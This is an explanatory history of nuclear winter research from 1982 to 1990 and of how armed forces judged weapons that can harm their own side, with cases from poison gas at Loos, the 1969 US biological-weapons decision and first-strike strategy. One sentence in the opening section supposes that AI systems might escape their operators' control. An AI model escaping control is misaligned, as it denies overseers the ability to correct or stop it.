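# Nuclear winter research and changing military views of self-destructive weapons

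## Weapons that can harm their own user, and how armed forces judged them before 1982

Nuclear winter is severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface caused by smoke from fires lit in a nuclear war. Scientists named the idea in 1983, and some of them concluded that a country that launched a large nuclear attack might ruin itself even if its enemy never fired back. Armed forces already had experience with weapons that could harm the side using them. Poison gas drifts with the wind, diseases spread, and radioactive fallout crosses borders. AI systems that escape their operators' control may pose the same problem. In each case, the practical issue is how much a weapon's danger to its own user makes armed forces value it less.

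### Deterrence and the value of a weapon

Nuclear strategy rests largely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is only as good as the weapons that would survive an attack. A first strike is an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both put missiles in hardened underground silos and in submarines at sea, so that neither could be confident of destroying all the other's weapons at once.

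Planners also distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at the enemy's military forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases and command posts, from countervalue targeting, which aims at its cities and industry. A first strike has to be mainly counterforce, because its purpose is to disarm the enemy. Retaliation can be either, and a threat against cities needs fewer surviving weapons and less accuracy. The two kinds of target overlap geographically, since many bases and headquarters are in or near cities.

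A weapon's military value is what it is worth to its owner. It consists of value in use, which is what firing the weapon achieves, and value in possession, which is what owning it deters or compels. A government may consider a missile well worth the money even if it hopes never to fire it.

For value in use, a simple sum keeps the considerations apart:

net value of use = gain from the attack − the enemy's retaliation − self-harm

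Self-harm here means the damage a weapon does to its own user, not counting enemy retaliation. No government could measure gains, retaliation and self-harm precisely, but invented numbers show how they interact. An attack that gains 100 and provokes retaliation that does 300 in damage has a net value of −200. If a first strike destroys nine-tenths of the enemy's weapons on the ground, retaliation falls to 30 and the net value rises to +70. Self-harm of 80 then lowers it to −10. A better first strike reduces retaliation but not self-harm, which may increase if the strike is bigger.

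Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, so a weapon that would be disastrous to fire can still be worth owning if the enemy thinks its owner might fire it anyway, out of anger, confusion or a prior commitment. That belief can weaken if the enemy knows the weapon would also harm its owner. Strategists use the term self-deterrence for restraint that comes from fear of a weapon's effects on its user rather than fear of retaliation.

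### Chlorine at Loos, 1915

German troops made the first successful gas attack of the First World War at Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. They opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches (Faith, 2016, *Gas Warfare*). Britain condemned the use of gas but then adopted it. On 25 September 1915, at the start of the Battle of Loos in northern France, British engineers released chlorine ahead of the infantry. In some places it blew back into the British trenches, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos*. In others it hung in no man's land, so thick that one officer could not see ten yards and lost sight of the landmarks he was meant to follow.

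The British plan called for 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine. A popular history, *The Battle of Loos, 1915*, counts 2,632 British gas casualties from the blowback, very few of them fatal. The British Army suffered over 50,000 casualties in the whole battle, so its own gas accounted for about one in twenty. The gas companies, who handled the cylinders, fared worse. They lost 149 soldiers below officer rank on the first day, 72 of them to gas, according to The Long, Long Trail's *Special Battalions and Companies of the Royal Engineers*. The companies released gas again eighteen days later, in the same battle.

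Armies changed the means of delivery. A cylinder released gas among the user's own troops, and the wind determined where it went. Heller (1984), in *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, describes devices that released the gas closer to the enemy. The 4-inch Stokes mortar, which the British introduced in July 1916, threw six to nine pounds of chemical between 800 and 1,000 metres. The Livens projector, a steel tube set in a trench at forty-five degrees, threw thirty to forty pounds as far as 1,900 metres. The British fired 3,728 of them in a single operation at Lens in March 1918. Artillery shells could burst behind the enemy's line, and the gas then drifted back over the trenches.

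Shells mattered most to the Germans because the prevailing wind on the Western Front blew from west to east, towards their own lines. They made their last cylinder attack in August 1916 but went on using gas in shells. The British usually had the wind behind them and kept cylinders until the end of the war. Heller also attributes this to a shortage of shells and to intelligence reports that dense clouds caused mass casualties. By 1918 British troops were releasing gas from cylinders on light railway trucks just behind the front trenches, in concentrations so heavy that they first had to move their own men out of the way.

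None of this made gas safe for its user. *Doughboys and Gas* (Military History Now, 2015) describes an accident on 31 May 1918, when American and French artillery had orders to saturate the town of Lahayville with over 1,600 shells of phosgene, a lung irritant. A strong, steady wind blew the gas back over 300 American soldiers, and 236 became casualties. Yet the armies accepted such accidents. The Western Front Association's *Gas Gas Gas* puts wartime use at some 68,000 tons for Germany, almost 37,000 for France and just over 25,000 for Britain, of which the 140 tons at Loos were well under one per cent.

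When gas harmed the army that released it, the harm was local and soon apparent, and soldiers could reduce it by waiting for better weather or releasing the gas farther from their own troops. Because the enemy was already using gas too, an army that gave it up would have avoided the blowback but still faced gas attacks.

### The decision on biological weapons, 1969

Better delivery could not solve the same problem for biological weapons, which infect people, animals or crops with disease. In 1969 the United States held stocks of lethal agents, agents meant only to incapacitate, and crop diseases such as wheat rust. President Richard Nixon had the National Security Council review them along with chemical weapons. On 25 November he announced that the United States would renounce all biological weapons and confine its biological work to defensive research. Nixon (1969) explained in *Remarks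 Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that these weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and affect the health of future generations.

Self-harm was less prominent in the secret documents. A summary that National Security Council staff prepared for a meeting on 30 October called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could count on confining their effects even to a large target area. But this was mainly given as a reason the weapons would not work well. According to the summary, lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility" because they were unreliable and hard to control, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant in an all-out war, and a reply in kind would come too late. The defender would first have to detect the attack, then deliver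 its own agents, then wait for people to fall ill.

The agents also decayed in storage, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust cost $800,000 a year. The staff judged that the political damage from keeping a full capability would be "unacceptable". Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological warfare, which the United States could support only if it limited itself to defensive research. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended that limit. According to the typed text, all other agencies agreed, but someone added "except JCS" by hand, meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The senior officers were therefore the least persuaded, and civilians made the decision.

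It is hard to say how much the risk of self-harm influenced this decision. A weapon that its user cannot control may miss the enemy and may also harm the user. Nixon's public statements about epidemics point to the danger to the user, while the staff's reasoning relies more on the chance of missing the enemy. Possessing biological weapons also had little value to offset either risk.

Nixon decided the future of chemical and biological weapons on the same day. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) ended the offensive biological programme but kept chemical weapons, to deter their use by others and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The United States had renounced first use of chemical weapons but held about 30,000 tons of agents. Some officials had argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter chemical as well as biological attacks, so redundancy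 alone cannot explain why only chemical weapons were kept. Nerve agents, however, acted very quickly and suited a battlefield. If an enemy used gas first, retaliating with gas would force its soldiers to wear the same masks and heavy protective clothing as the Americans. A later interagency committee, the NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group, again argued that the ability to retaliate would limit any advantage an adversary could expect from using gas first.

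### Fallout and ozone, 1954 to 1979

Scientists learned largely by accident what nuclear weapons could do far from their targets. *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a mid-1970s booklet from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (online at Atomic Archive), gives several examples. In 1954 American scientists set off a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, expecting a yield of about 8 megatons, equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat some 90 miles downwind and on the inhabitants of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles away, and the test contaminated 7,000 square miles of ocean. In 1962 a burst 250 miles above another Pacific island severely damaged several satellites. Other tests disrupted long-distance radio, and researchers discovered that a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse could upset electrical equipment, including some in the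 systems that control nuclear weapons.

In April 1974 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to study the worldwide effects of a nuclear war. The National Research Council published the resulting study, *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, in 1975. It assumed explosions totalling about 10,000 megatons and focused on countries far from them. Earlier work had dealt mostly with fallout, but the new concern was ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

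When a nuclear fireball heats air intensely and the air then cools fast, some of its nitrogen and oxygen becomes nitric oxide. Large explosions lift this gas into the stratosphere, where it acts as a catalyst. A nitric oxide molecule breaks up an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that atom and can break up another. The agency's booklet, in the chapter on ozone at Atomic Archive, estimates that explosions produce up to 5,000 tons of nitric oxide per megaton, or 50 million tons for a 10,000-megaton war.

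The Academy estimated that such a war could remove 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the southern. Recovery would probably take three to ten years. People in temperate countries would suffer disabling sunburn, and those in the far north would suffer snow blindness. The ozone loss might also cool the Earth's surface by between a negligible amount and a few degrees. A cooling of one degree Celsius would end commercial wheat growing in Canada. The agency, in its booklet, dismissed as far-fetched the popular fear that radioactivity from fallout could build up until it killed all life on the planet.

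These findings implied that a country launching a first strike would harm itself with its own weapons, even if it suffered no retaliation. It would be one of the countries distant from the explosions, and if it lay in the northern hemisphere, as both superpowers did, it would be under the more depleted part of the ozone layer. But the Academy's figures described a war in which explosions totalled 10,000 megatons, and a strike by one side might involve much less. The range of 30 to 70 per cent was also very wide.

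Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, returned to the subject in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which is available on Atomic Archive. In a chapter headed "Incalculable Effects", the report summarised the Academy as finding that a large nuclear war might do irreversible damage to the environment. Military planners estimated the damage a warhead would do to a silo or a factory, but they had no comparable way to account for an effect that might be trivial or might ruin their own country's harvests.

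Neither superpower appears to have changed its targeting or the size of its forces because of the study. American and Soviet designers were replacing some very large warheads with several smaller ones, which would send less nitric oxide into the stratosphere, but they did so to hit more targets with each missile and to hit them more accurately.

### The position in 1982

By later estimates, the United States had roughly 23,000 nuclear warheads in 1982 and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000. The American total had fallen since its peak in the 1960s, while the Soviet total was still rising.

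American policy relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attacker. In the 1960s Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara measured the adequacy of American forces by whether they could still destroy a large share of the Soviet population and industry after absorbing a first strike. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter put more weight on targeting Soviet leaders and military forces, on the view that the Soviet leadership valued these most. The two approaches differed on which losses would deter Moscow, but both relied on American weapons to inflict them.

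The main dispute of the period also assumed that the danger to an attacker came from retaliation. Critics of American policy warned of a "window of vulnerability", in which accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most of the American missiles in silos. The president would then have mainly submarines and surviving bombers, and might hesitate to use them against Soviet cities for fear of losing American cities. Their opponents replied that the surviving weapons were more than enough to make such an attack suicidal. Both sides were arguing about the size and credibility of the retaliation, and neither gave any real weight to the harm that several thousand nuclear explosions on American soil might do to the Soviet Union even if the United States did not retaliate.

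## The climate studies of 1982 to 1990

The first research to quantify this kind of self-harm began with ozone. In the early 1980s *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, planned a special issue on the effects of nuclear war, and its editors asked Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. Crutzen, a Dutch chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, had helped work out how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. He wrote the article with John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado. The editors gave all their authors the same imaginary war, set in June 1985, in which 14,741 warheads exploded with a total yield of 5,742 megatons.

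Crutzen and Birks ran their ozone models first. The danger looked less serious than in 1975 because of the switch to smaller warheads. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a critical history of the research, reports that the *Ambio* war caused no significant loss of stratospheric ozone in their model. They then turned to the lower atmosphere. Smog forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel vapours, and the fires of a nuclear war would release plenty of both. But smog could not form if smoke from the fires blocked the sunlight. Birks and Stephens (1986), in *Possible Toxic Environments Following a Nuclear War*, explain that this doubt led to the first estimates of how much smoke such fires would make. Crutzen also thought that the Academy's 1975 study had concentrated on dust and neglected the smoke of burning cities and forests, according to *The Discovery of Global Warming*,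 a history of climate science.

In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*, Crutzen and Birks (1982) estimated that a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 per cent. As Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, the 1982 study dealt mainly with forest fires and did not try to calculate temperatures.

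### From Mars to TTAPS

Planetary scientists were already studying how dust in the air affects a planet's temperature. In 1971 the American spacecraft Mariner 9 had reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm, and its instruments showed that the dust warmed the upper air while the ground below cooled. The astronomer Carl Sagan, of Cornell University, studied these results with his former student James Pollack. They and Brian Toon, another of Sagan's former students, applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, recalls that their calculated cooling after a large eruption, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, which gave atmospheric scientists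 another reason to model a darkened Earth.

Sagan, Pollack and Toon joined Thomas Ackerman, a colleague of Pollack and Toon at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Richard Turco, who had studied nuclear explosions for years at the consultancy R&D Associates. They were calculating the effects of dust when they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke, and they added smoke to their calculations. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. Sagan became the public face of the work, but a friend of the group cited in Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* said his scientific contribution was small.

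In April 1983 almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review a draft of *Nuclear Winter*. The group then corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and changed its main scenario from a 10,000-megaton war to a 5,000-megaton one. Martin's source for this was Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who said that the two changes together left the climatic results unchanged. The paper appeared in *Science* that December (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983). Scientists soon called both the paper and its authors TTAPS, from the authors' initials.

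### From a burning city to a failed harvest

A nuclear winter requires a series of events, and if any one of them is weak, the cooling is milder. Most of the later disagreements are about individual events in this series. The fullest early account of the series is a two-volume study published in 1985 and 1986 by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international scientific body. *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Turco, 1986) reprints the study's summary of the physical effects.

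The effect on climate depends first on where the warheads explode. Missile silos are so strong that destroying them takes powerful explosions at or near ground level, and each megaton exploded on the ground lifts about 100,000 tons of dust and debris. Cities, factories and airfields are much weaker, so smaller warheads can destroy them from the air, and these explosions start fires. The flash and blast can devastate up to 500 square kilometres per megaton. SCOPE concluded that the amount of smoke depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industry than on anything else about the war.

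The fires may then spread, merge or go out. On flat ground in light wind they can merge into a firestorm, in which a column of hot air rises from the centre and draws in wind from every side. A firestorm burns nearly everything inside it and carries the smoke high. Hiroshima had one in 1945, while Nagasaki, which lies among hills, did not. Rubble and gaps between buildings can also limit fires. Scouras and colleagues list the causes of firestorms among the questions researchers still need to settle.

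SCOPE counted more than ten billion tons of burnable wood and paper in the cities and suburbs of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union, and a few billion tons of oil, plastics, asphalt and similar materials in the developed world. Fewer than 100 of the largest urban areas held at least a quarter of all the combustible material. Oil and plastics matter more than their weight suggests, because at least half of their smoke is pure carbon, the black soot that absorbs sunlight. Carbon makes up a quarter to a third of the smoke from wood and paper in cities, and only about a tenth of the smoke from forest fires. Crutzen, Galbally and Brühl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, estimated that a large war would produce more than 100 million tons of black smoke. Nobody had measured the smoke from a fire the size of a city, so all such estimates were extrapolated from much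 smaller fires.

Rain removes some of the smoke almost at once. At Hiroshima, 5 to 10 centimetres of black, sooty rain fell within three hours of the explosion. SCOPE assumed that rain would wash out 30 to 50 per cent of the smoke on the first day, and called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment. The remaining smoke would total 50 to 150 million tons, including about 30 million tons of pure carbon.

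The remaining smoke falls out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, but it can last a year or more in the stratosphere, where there is almost no rain. Hot plumes can carry smoke 10 to 15 kilometres up, about as high as the stratosphere. Smoke that stops lower may still get there, because its black particles absorb sunlight and warm the surrounding air, which then rises and carries the smoke with it.

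The smoke cools the ground because its particles are very small. They block incoming visible light but let through most of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect. Ordinary clouds also block sunlight, but they keep the ground warmer by sending much of the infrared back down. Land cools within days, but the sea holds so much heat that its surface cools by only a few degrees, so coasts stay milder than continental interiors.

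The last effect in the chain is damage to crops. The 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora cooled the world by an average of only about 1°C, but Europe and North America had hard frosts the following summer.

### The TTAPS calculations

TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, a single column of air reaching from the ground into the stratosphere. At each height, the model calculated how much light the smoke and dust blocked, how the particles collided and grew, how quickly they fell and how warm the air became. It had no winds to carry smoke sideways. The column stood over either land or sea, so the ocean could not warm the land. Sunlight stayed at its annual average, with no seasons. The model was simple enough to run quickly, so the group could simulate several dozen different wars.

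Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, sets out the main cases. Four of them were:

| Targets | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Source of smoke and dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and military forces (baseline) | 5,000 | 10,400 | City, suburban and forest fires; dust |
| Military forces only | 3,000 | 2,250 | Dust only |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | Fires in city centres |
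| Cities and military forces ("severe") | 10,000 | 16,160 | Fires; six times as much fine dust per megaton as in the 3,000-megaton case |

The baseline war produced about 225 million tons of smoke, over half of it from cities. Under the baseline assumptions, 12,000 square kilometres of city centre burned, with 10 grams of fuel on each square centimetre, or 1.2 billion tons in total. Of this fuel, 1.1 per cent became smoke, or 13 million tons. The suburbs had much less fuel on each square centimetre, but 230,000 square kilometres burned and 3.6 per cent of the fuel became smoke, giving 124 million tons. Forest fires supplied most of the rest.

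Average light levels in the northern hemisphere fell to a few per cent of normal. Inland temperatures fell from an annual average of about 13°C to around −20°C after a month, and were still below normal when the calculation stopped at 300 days. In the 10,000-megaton case, only about 0.1 per cent of normal daylight reached the ground, too little for plants to photosynthesise.

The 100-megaton case attracted the most attention, because it used less than 1 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals and made the hemisphere almost as dark as the baseline war did. Even so, the attack used 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, to set fire to the centres of 100 major cities. TTAPS also assumed that 3.3 per cent of the fuel in those centres became smoke at high altitude, three times the share it assumed for city centres in the baseline war.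 Martin argues that a more realistic 100-megaton attack would set far fewer cities alight and probably cause little cooling.

For a country considering a first strike, the 3,000-megaton attack on military targets is more relevant. TTAPS assumed that it started no fires and raised only 25,000 tons of fine dust per megaton. Even so, simulated temperatures over land fell temporarily by roughly 10°C, about as much as in an ice age. Sagan thought a real attack would also start many fires, since many military targets are near cities. But dust blocks sunlight much less effectively than soot, and the cooling depended on large ground-level explosions, which both superpowers needed less and less as their missiles became more accurate.

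Sagan inferred from these cases a rough threshold for severe effects of a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 powerful explosions on the ground. The threshold corresponded to about 100 million tons of smoke released almost at once. He used it to argue for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

Sagan also noted that the model left out winds, which would bring in warmer air from the oceans and might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C. Other omissions made the model's winter too short. The model assumed that rain would clear smoke from the whole lower atmosphere, though the upper part of that layer may be very dry. It also underestimated how much warm smoke above cold ground suppresses the vertical mixing that brings particles down.

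### How much sunlight gets through

Anyone can check the darkness in these studies with a pocket calculator. The key quantity is optical depth, a measure of how strongly a layer of smoke or dust blocks sunlight. Each added unit cuts the direct beam to about 37 per cent of its previous strength. For smoke spread evenly over an area,

optical depth = extinction coefficient × mass of smoke ÷ area

The extinction coefficient is the area of sunlight that each gram of smoke absorbs or scatters. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter in a National Research Council report of December 1984, gives 5.5 square metres per gram. The report's main scenario has 180 million tons of smoke, or 1.8 × 10¹⁴ grams. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere's 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, this smoke would have an optical depth of 5.5 × 1.8 ÷ 2.55, or about 3.9. With the sun directly overhead, the share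 of the direct beam that gets through is e^(−3.9), or about 2 per cent.

This is less than the total light at the ground, because some of the scattered light also reaches the ground. Only 2.0 of the 5.5 square metres represent absorption. If absorption were the only loss, the optical depth would be 1.4 and about 24 per cent of the light would get through. The true figure for an overhead sun lies between 2 and 24 per cent, and it drops quickly as the sun sinks because the light takes a longer path through the smoke. Birks and Stephens describe a similar calculation in which 200 million tons of smoke, spread over only the middle half of the hemisphere, absorb more than 99 per cent of the sunlight.

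Repeating the sum for other amounts of smoke gives the following:

| Smoke (million tons) | Optical depth | Direct beam left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12% |
| 180 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 650 | 14 | less than 0.001% |

Above about 100 million tons, extra smoke makes the days only slightly colder because so little light already reaches the ground, but it prolongs the darkness. The National Academies chapter calls this saturation. With the smoke confined to the belt between 30° and 70° north, where most of the targets are, the chapter finds that saturation ends at about 40 to 50 million tons, and that the darkness and cold lessen quickly below this level. The table also helps explain why later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. The light fades steeply between 20 and 100 million tons, but a mild effect does not become a catastrophe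 at any single point.

### Better models and milder winters

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow published the first three-dimensional calculation, *On the Modeling of the Climatic Consequences of the Nuclear War*, in 1983. They used a general circulation model, which simulates winds, heat and moisture around the whole globe. The model was coarse, with only two atmospheric layers and a grid of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, so one cell could cover much of Western Europe. It included a simple ocean but used annual average sunlight, and the smoke did not move with the winds.

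In the Soviet model, temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents fell by tens of degrees. The heated smoke layer also changed the circulation of the atmosphere and drove air from the northern hemisphere across the equator, an effect that a model of a single column of air cannot show. Sagan credited Aleksandrov and other Soviet scientists with independent confirmation, but they had confirmed only part of the chain of reasoning. Their model was adapted from an American one and started from similar amounts of smoke, so its results provided little evidence about how much cities would burn or how much of the smoke rain would remove.

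In its December 1984 report, the National Research Council examined the earlier links more thoroughly. Its main scenario used half of all American and Soviet strategic warheads, excluding any above 1.5 megatons, for a total of 6,500 megatons. About 1,000 cities caught fire and 250,000 square kilometres burned. The committee assumed that rain would promptly remove about half the smoke, leaving the 180 million tons in the worked example. Winds would close most of the gap in the smoke over the Atlantic in about three days. Daylight between 30° and 70° north would average about 10 per cent of normal, less than on a very cloudy day, for about two weeks. The estimated ozone loss was smaller than in the 1975 estimate, peaking at 17 per cent in the northern hemisphere, although Birks and Stephens report that it rose to 43 per cent when the committee added 100 bombs of 20 megatons each.

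The committee concluded that a severe climatic effect was a clear possibility, but it did not claim to know how severe. It estimated the smoke at 20 to 650 million tons. If the smoke covered the hemisphere evenly, about two-thirds of the direct sunlight would get through at the low end and practically none at the high end. The climate models of the time could not narrow this range because it came from uncertainty about fires and rain.

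The SCOPE study came next. It involved 300 scientists from more than 30 countries over three years, according to Malone's letter to *The Scientist*, *Nuclear Winter*. SCOPE assumed a war of about 6,000 megatons with more than 12,000 warheads, and paid close attention to the seasons, which TTAPS had left out. If the war came between spring and early autumn, temperatures under dense patches of smoke could fall by 20 to 40°C within a few days, and average summer temperatures across the northern mid-latitudes could drop to those of autumn or early winter for weeks. If it came in winter, there would be less sunlight to lose, so the first weeks might in many places be hard to tell from an ordinary severe winter. Smoke that rose high enough could then cool the whole globe by several degrees for months or years.

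Further research cast doubt on some steps in the nuclear winter argument. In 1985 two American researchers, Small and Bush, estimated that explosions away from cities would burn 10 to 100 times less vegetation than earlier studies had assumed. The SCOPE report questioned their assumptions and raised the estimate about tenfold, but Turco agreed that forest fires were a secondary source of smoke. The cooling also depended on how black the smoke was. In simulations described by Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987), land under a cloud with an optical depth of 3 cooled about 5°C more when the smoke absorbed half of the light it intercepted than when it absorbed three-tenths.

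The best-known revision was "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", a 1986 *Foreign Affairs* article by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. In their model, winds moved the smoke, rain removed some of it, and the oceans warmed the land. For a July war that produced about as much smoke as the National Research Council had assumed, land in the northern mid-latitudes cooled by an average of roughly 12°C, about a third of the fall in the TTAPS baseline. The cold lasted weeks rather than many months. Thompson and Schneider thought "nuclear autumn" was a better description. They considered human extinction extremely unlikely, but did not think they had disproved the basic idea.

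Turco had argued that the old and new results conflicted less than they seemed to. He wrote that, allowing for the oceans and for normal differences between the seasons, the original temperature falls were very similar to those in the new models. This is partly right, because the average cooling over a continent is always less than the cooling under its thickest smoke. But the 1983 model had lacked oceans and seasons, and Sagan had expected winds and oceans to reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, not two-thirds.

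In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) revised their original estimates partway towards the milder figures. They estimated that a large war in summer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C. Local cooling could reach 35°C, and parts of the continents might have frost in midsummer. By then the main groups largely agreed on the average cooling for a given amount of high-altitude smoke, but the amount of smoke was still uncertain.

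### Kuwait, 1991

Oil fires in Kuwait provided a partial test the following year. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells in February 1991, and the last burned until November. Sagan had warned in January that the smoke from such fires might rise high enough to weaken the Asian monsoon and damage harvests in South Asia.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke of the University of Washington flew through the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires in the spring of 1991, when some 4.6 million barrels were burning every day, and reported their measurements in *Science* in 1992. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, and the ground beneath it cooled by several degrees. But they found little smoke above about 6 kilometres, far below the stratosphere. There was also less smoke than scientists had expected, it was less black, and it soon left the atmosphere.

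The smoke stayed low partly because each well was a small, separate fire. Hundreds of these fires, scattered over several oilfields, did not produce the single powerful column of hot air that rises from a burning city. Stable air above the desert also held the plumes down. Salt water came up with the oil in many wells, which made some of the smoke white and helped its particles attract moisture, so clouds could remove them. Sunlight warmed the smoke, but not enough to lift much of it into the stratosphere before it thinned out.

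The fires also produced far less soot than the war studies assumed. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tons a day, or roughly 800,000 tons over eight months at that rate, whereas the SCOPE estimate was about 30 million tons of carbon within days. The Kuwait fires are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a firestorm. They did show that heavy black smoke will not necessarily rise to the stratosphere by itself, and they gave more reason to question the earlier studies' assumptions about smoke height and soot.

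### The danger to harvests

The difference between 35°C and 12°C of cooling matters less for farming than for keeping warm. Crops need enough warmth over the whole growing season, and one frost in July can kill a field of maize. Rice produces little grain if the nights are too cold while it is flowering. Sagan cited an estimate by two agricultural scientists that a fall of 12 to 15°C would by itself eliminate wheat and maize production in the United States, even with farm machinery and supplies intact. The average cooling in Thompson and Schneider's milder model was at the edge of this range.

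Loss of rain could be as harmful as cold. The summer monsoon depends on land becoming warmer than the sea, but smoke would cool the land before the sea. SCOPE found that the monsoon rains could almost disappear in the weeks after a summer war, and could remain weak if smoke stayed in the stratosphere. The danger extended to countries such as India, even if no warhead hit them. Malone reports that SCOPE judged the climatic effects of the smoke might do more harm worldwide than the explosions themselves.

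The more extreme claims did not hold up as well. In an article published alongside TTAPS, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, wrote that human extinction was possible. Martin objects that they listed many dangers without explaining how everyone would die. They did not consider places such as Tasmania, an island in the milder southern hemisphere with hydroelectric power and many sheep. Martin also notes that rich countries could make their food last much longer by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, and that poor countries could grow food on land now used for export crops. These measures would need working transport and some public order, which a country at war might no longer have.

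The United States and the Soviet Union both grew most of their grain in the belt of latitude where the smoke would be thickest. An attacker could lower the immediate risk to its crops by striking in January, when few crops would be in the ground and the weaker sunlight would lift less of the smoke. But any smoke that reached the stratosphere could still be there in the spring, and a cooling of even a few degrees would then reduce the attacker's next harvest.

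## The argument that a first strike would destroy the attacker, 1983 to 1990

In the winter 1983/84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan set out what he thought the TTAPS results meant for nuclear strategy. He had discussed the article with several people who had shaped that strategy, or shown them a draft, among them Robert McNamara and the physicist Edward Teller, though he took sole responsibility for its conclusions. His argument had four steps:

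1. If more than roughly 500 to 2,000 nuclear warheads explode, smoke and dust cause a climatic catastrophe that reaches the attacker's own country.
2. A first strike that could disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads.
3. Launching such a strike would therefore be "national suicide", even if the victim never fired back.
4. While the world's arsenals exceed the threshold, an accident, a misjudgement or a mad leader could bring on the same catastrophe, so governments should cut them to below it.

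The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, which were intended for targets in each other's homelands. Sagan was asking them to give up more than 90 per cent. In 1984 Dan Horowitz, Robert Lieber, Edward Luttwak and other critics disputed his policy conclusions in *Foreign Affairs*, and the argument continued in strategy journals for the rest of the decade.

### Self-harm without retaliation

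More accurate missiles, more warheads on each missile and better ways of finding submarines all seemed likely to raise the net value of a first strike by reducing the enemy's retaliation. Sagan claimed that the strike's harm to the attacker could outweigh the gain even if the enemy did not retaliate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first strike is worth 100 to the attacker and destroys every enemy weapon, so the enemy can't retaliate. If smoke from the strike then does 500 in damage to the attacker's own country, the strike's net value falls from 100 to −400.

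If a first strike would gain the attacker 100 units and a resulting disaster would do it 500 units of harm, the attacker loses on average once the chance of disaster exceeds one in five. A government could therefore accept that the climate models were very uncertain and still decide that a first strike was not worth the risk.

Fear of nuclear winter is a stronger restraint on a planned attack than on a panicked one. A leader planning an attack can choose to stay at peace instead. A leader who expects the enemy to attack within the hour has less reason to wait, because smoke from the enemy's strike would cause much of the climatic harm anyway. Sagan hoped that fear of nuclear winter would also make panic less likely. He thought each government would have a little less reason to fear a first strike if both knew that one was irrational.

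### Whether a first strike would reach the threshold

Sagan counted about 1,050 American land-based missiles and 1,400 Soviet ones. Each side also had several dozen bomber bases, plus command centres and submarine ports. An attacker would need two or three warheads per target for a high probability of destroying it. A first strike would therefore require between about 2,200 warheads (two for each of about 1,100 American targets) and 4,500 (three for each of about 1,500 Soviet targets).

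Even a strike of this size would probably miss 10 to 40 per cent of the silos, along with most of the submarines at sea and the bombers already in the air. Sagan thought that if the victim had 5,000 warheads and fired only 500 of them, all at cities, those alone could cause the catastrophe.

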